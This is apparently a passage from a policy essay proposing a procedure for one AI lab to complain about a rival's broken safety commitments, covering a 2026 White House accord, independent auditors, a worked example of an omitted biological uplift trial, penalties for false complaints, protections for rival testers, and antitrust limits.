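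The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, adopts part of this idea. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

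In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If they keep to the timetable, each lab will soon have an outside auditor who could investigate a rival's complaint. The accused lab would have hired that auditor, though, and its board could keep the findings private.

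People who sell audits have criticised the accord too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argued that a credible market would protect careful firms from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers would profit from stricter rules, but the problem they describe is real. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body like the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies, with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation.

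Government testers may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have excellent access, but a complaint about a politically favoured lab would test their independence.

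Better audits also can't enforce limits that don't exist. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from finishing first but bear only part of the added risk of catastrophe. In one scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable would stretch this to 69 months. The accord, by contrast, doesn't slow the labs in the model, because each still gains as much from speeding up. The numbers rest on assumed inputs, but the general point also applies to complaints, since a rival can't usefully report a lab for racing if no rule limits its speed.

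### A procedure for complaints

A regulator could model its handling of complaints between labs on the older industries, with accredited auditors doing the technical work. The time limits here are only examples.

1. The complainant identifies the duty it believes the other lab broke and files its evidence within 30 days of learning of the problem. A deadline, like the one for bid protests, makes it harder to save a complaint for the week of a rival's launch.
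2. It states what it could gain, including any contract, share sale or recruitment drive that the complaint might affect. "We compete with this company" isn't specific enough.
3. The accused lab has 15 working days to reply and provide its records. If it promised a test, it must show that it ran the test, just as an advertiser must support its claims.
4. A neutral checker examines the records, interviews staff and, if necessary, repeats tests. The complainant's employees don't see the other lab's files.
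5. Within another 30 working days, the checker publishes a finding that the complaint was right, wrong or impossible to settle, with reasons.
6. A complainant that knew its claim was false, or didn't care whether it was true, pays the costs of the case and a fine. One that made an honest mistake doesn't.

A complaint wouldn't by itself delay a rival's product. Otherwise labs would have the same reason to file weak objections as the drug companies that petitioned against generics. The regulator could still order a delay if it found evidence of serious danger. For urgent cases, it could shorten the process to a week, as Project Zero does for flaws that attackers are already using.

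The complainant also couldn't stop the check by withdrawing, even if the two labs settled their differences as part of a computing deal.

### A missing test

Suppose a lab called Alder promises in its framework to run a human uplift trial before every major release, to measure whether the model helps people make biological weapons. On 1 March, Alder launches a model whose system card describes 14 tests but no uplift trial.

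Birch, a competitor, can't tell whether Alder skipped the trial or ran it and left out the result, but it doesn't need to know this to file a complaint. On 10 March it submits dated copies of the framework and the card, alleges only that the card omits a promised test, and discloses that both labs are bidding for the same hospital contract. The checker confirms that the promise exists and gives Alder until 31 March to reply.

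Alder's records should make the rest fairly easy. A human trial leaves traces in several departments, including payments to participants, time-stamped results and notes from the meeting that approved the launch. It would be difficult to fake all of these in three weeks without anyone noticing. By the middle of May the checker publishes one of these findings:

| What the records show | Published finding | What Alder must do |
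|---|---|---|
| Alder ran the trial before launch and found no serious problem | It kept its promise to test, but the card was incomplete | Correct the card |
| Alder ran the trial before launch and left out a worrying result | It concealed a safety result | Disclose the result, strengthen the safeguards and face a possible penalty |
| Alder finished the trial after launch | It broke its promise, but has since done the test | Publish the dates and the result |
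| Alder never ran the trial | It broke its promise | Run the trial, and restrict the model's help with biology until it has the result |
| The records are missing or contradictory | It couldn't show that it had run the trial | The same |

Birch's complaint about the card is correct in every row. But in the first row, Alder's model is no more dangerous than its customers thought, so Birch would mislead them if it advertised the finding as proof that the product is unsafe. The checker could discourage this by stating plainly how serious the omission was. If Birch had instead removed a page of the card that described the trial, the checker would have noticed by comparing the copies, and Birch would have paid for the case.

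The procedure would work much less well if Birch had only heard a rumour that Alder's engineers were using an unreleased model without monitoring it. Birch would have no document to file, and the checker would reasonably refuse to search Alder's systems because of gossip. The person who started the rumour might have evidence, so a confidential channel for employees would be more useful. An engineer who had moved from Alder to Birch could use it too, if the rules covered former staff and overrode any agreement that stopped her from talking.

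### Secrets, workload and small companies

Because the details of an uplift trial could be dangerous, the checker could publish only the number of participants and whether the result crossed the lab's danger threshold. SB 53 already lets labs remove trade secrets and dangerous details from their published documents, as long as they describe what they removed, explain why and keep the full version for five years. An inspector could later use the full version to check whether the removals were justified.

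The number of complaints should be manageable at first. If each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index filed one a month, the regulator would receive 108 a year, fewer than the 143 cases the National Advertising Division closed in 2025. But reviewing complaints about AI tests requires specialists, and labs can pay them far more than an agency can. Filing may also become almost effortless, because a lab's own models can compare a rival's system card with the rival's framework within minutes. A limit of, say, three open complaints per company would force labs to choose their strongest ones, and the regulator could handle the most dangerous problems first.

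Large labs could still use complaints to wear down small ones. If answering a complaint takes four people three weeks, Google would barely notice, but a start-up with a ten-person safety team would lose much of its capacity. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a complaint procedure could use the same threshold. It should make an exception for small labs with very dangerous models, since a model's capacity for harm doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. Small companies that complain about large ones should pay little or nothing to file.

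Penalties for false complaints are the hardest part to get right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is 70% sure of its complaint and would gain $5 million if it won. If every losing complainant paid $20 million, the lab could expect to gain $3.5 million and lose $6 million, so it would not file, even though it was probably right. If only dishonest complainants paid, and the lab put its risk of being wrongly found dishonest at 2%, its expected penalty would fall to $400,000 and it would file. A lab that knew its complaint was false might have a 5% chance of winning and a 60% chance of being caught, so it would not file, because it could expect to gain $250,000 and lose $12 million.

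The penalty therefore has to depend on proof of dishonesty, which may be hard to find. The regulator could demand the complainant's internal messages, but only when it had evidence of bad faith, because routine searches would also frighten off honest complainants. A public record of how each lab's past complaints turned out would also help, by giving labs the kind of track record that short sellers already advertise.

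### Protection for people who test

A rival often needs to test a model before it can file evidence, and the model's maker can close the rival's account for that. Under a 2022 US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or cutting off access, and it isn't clear how far it covers tests of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

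Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which would protect people from liability for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would cover only auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless testers remain responsible for any harm they cause.

Rival labs would need stricter conditions than academics, because they could use safety testing as cover for copying a model. The rules could require them to register their test accounts, keep within an agreed number of questions, report dangerous faults privately first and promise not to train their own models on the answers. An auditor could check their records afterwards. In return, the model's maker couldn't close the accounts or sue just because it disliked the results. The protection shouldn't cover breaking into a company's internal systems, even if the intruder finds something important.

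### Antitrust limits on contact between labs

A lab that finds a fault in a rival's work may want to discuss it with the rival before complaining, and several labs may want to compare evidence. Antitrust law makes labs cautious about this, because competitors who meet to discuss safety could also fix prices, divide up customers or agree to hold back products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even an unfounded fear of investigation can deter labs from testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what the law allows.

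Some contacts between labs carry much more antitrust risk than others. Two labs that exchange the technical details of a jailbreak give each other little commercial information. But labs that agree to pause development until they fix a shared problem are restricting output, which is one of antitrust law's main concerns, even if the pause makes everyone safer. Felstead suggests official guidance and new laws modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing. These should protect specific safety work and leave labs liable for any other agreement, including a pact not to report each other's failures.

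A complaint procedure would need less of this protection, because labs could send their evidence to the checker without talking to each other. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine would probably protect such filings. The checker could also combine the evidence. If three labs reported the same fault in a fourth lab's model, the checker could ask each lab how it had found the fault, and learn whether they had discovered it independently or were repeating the same rumour.
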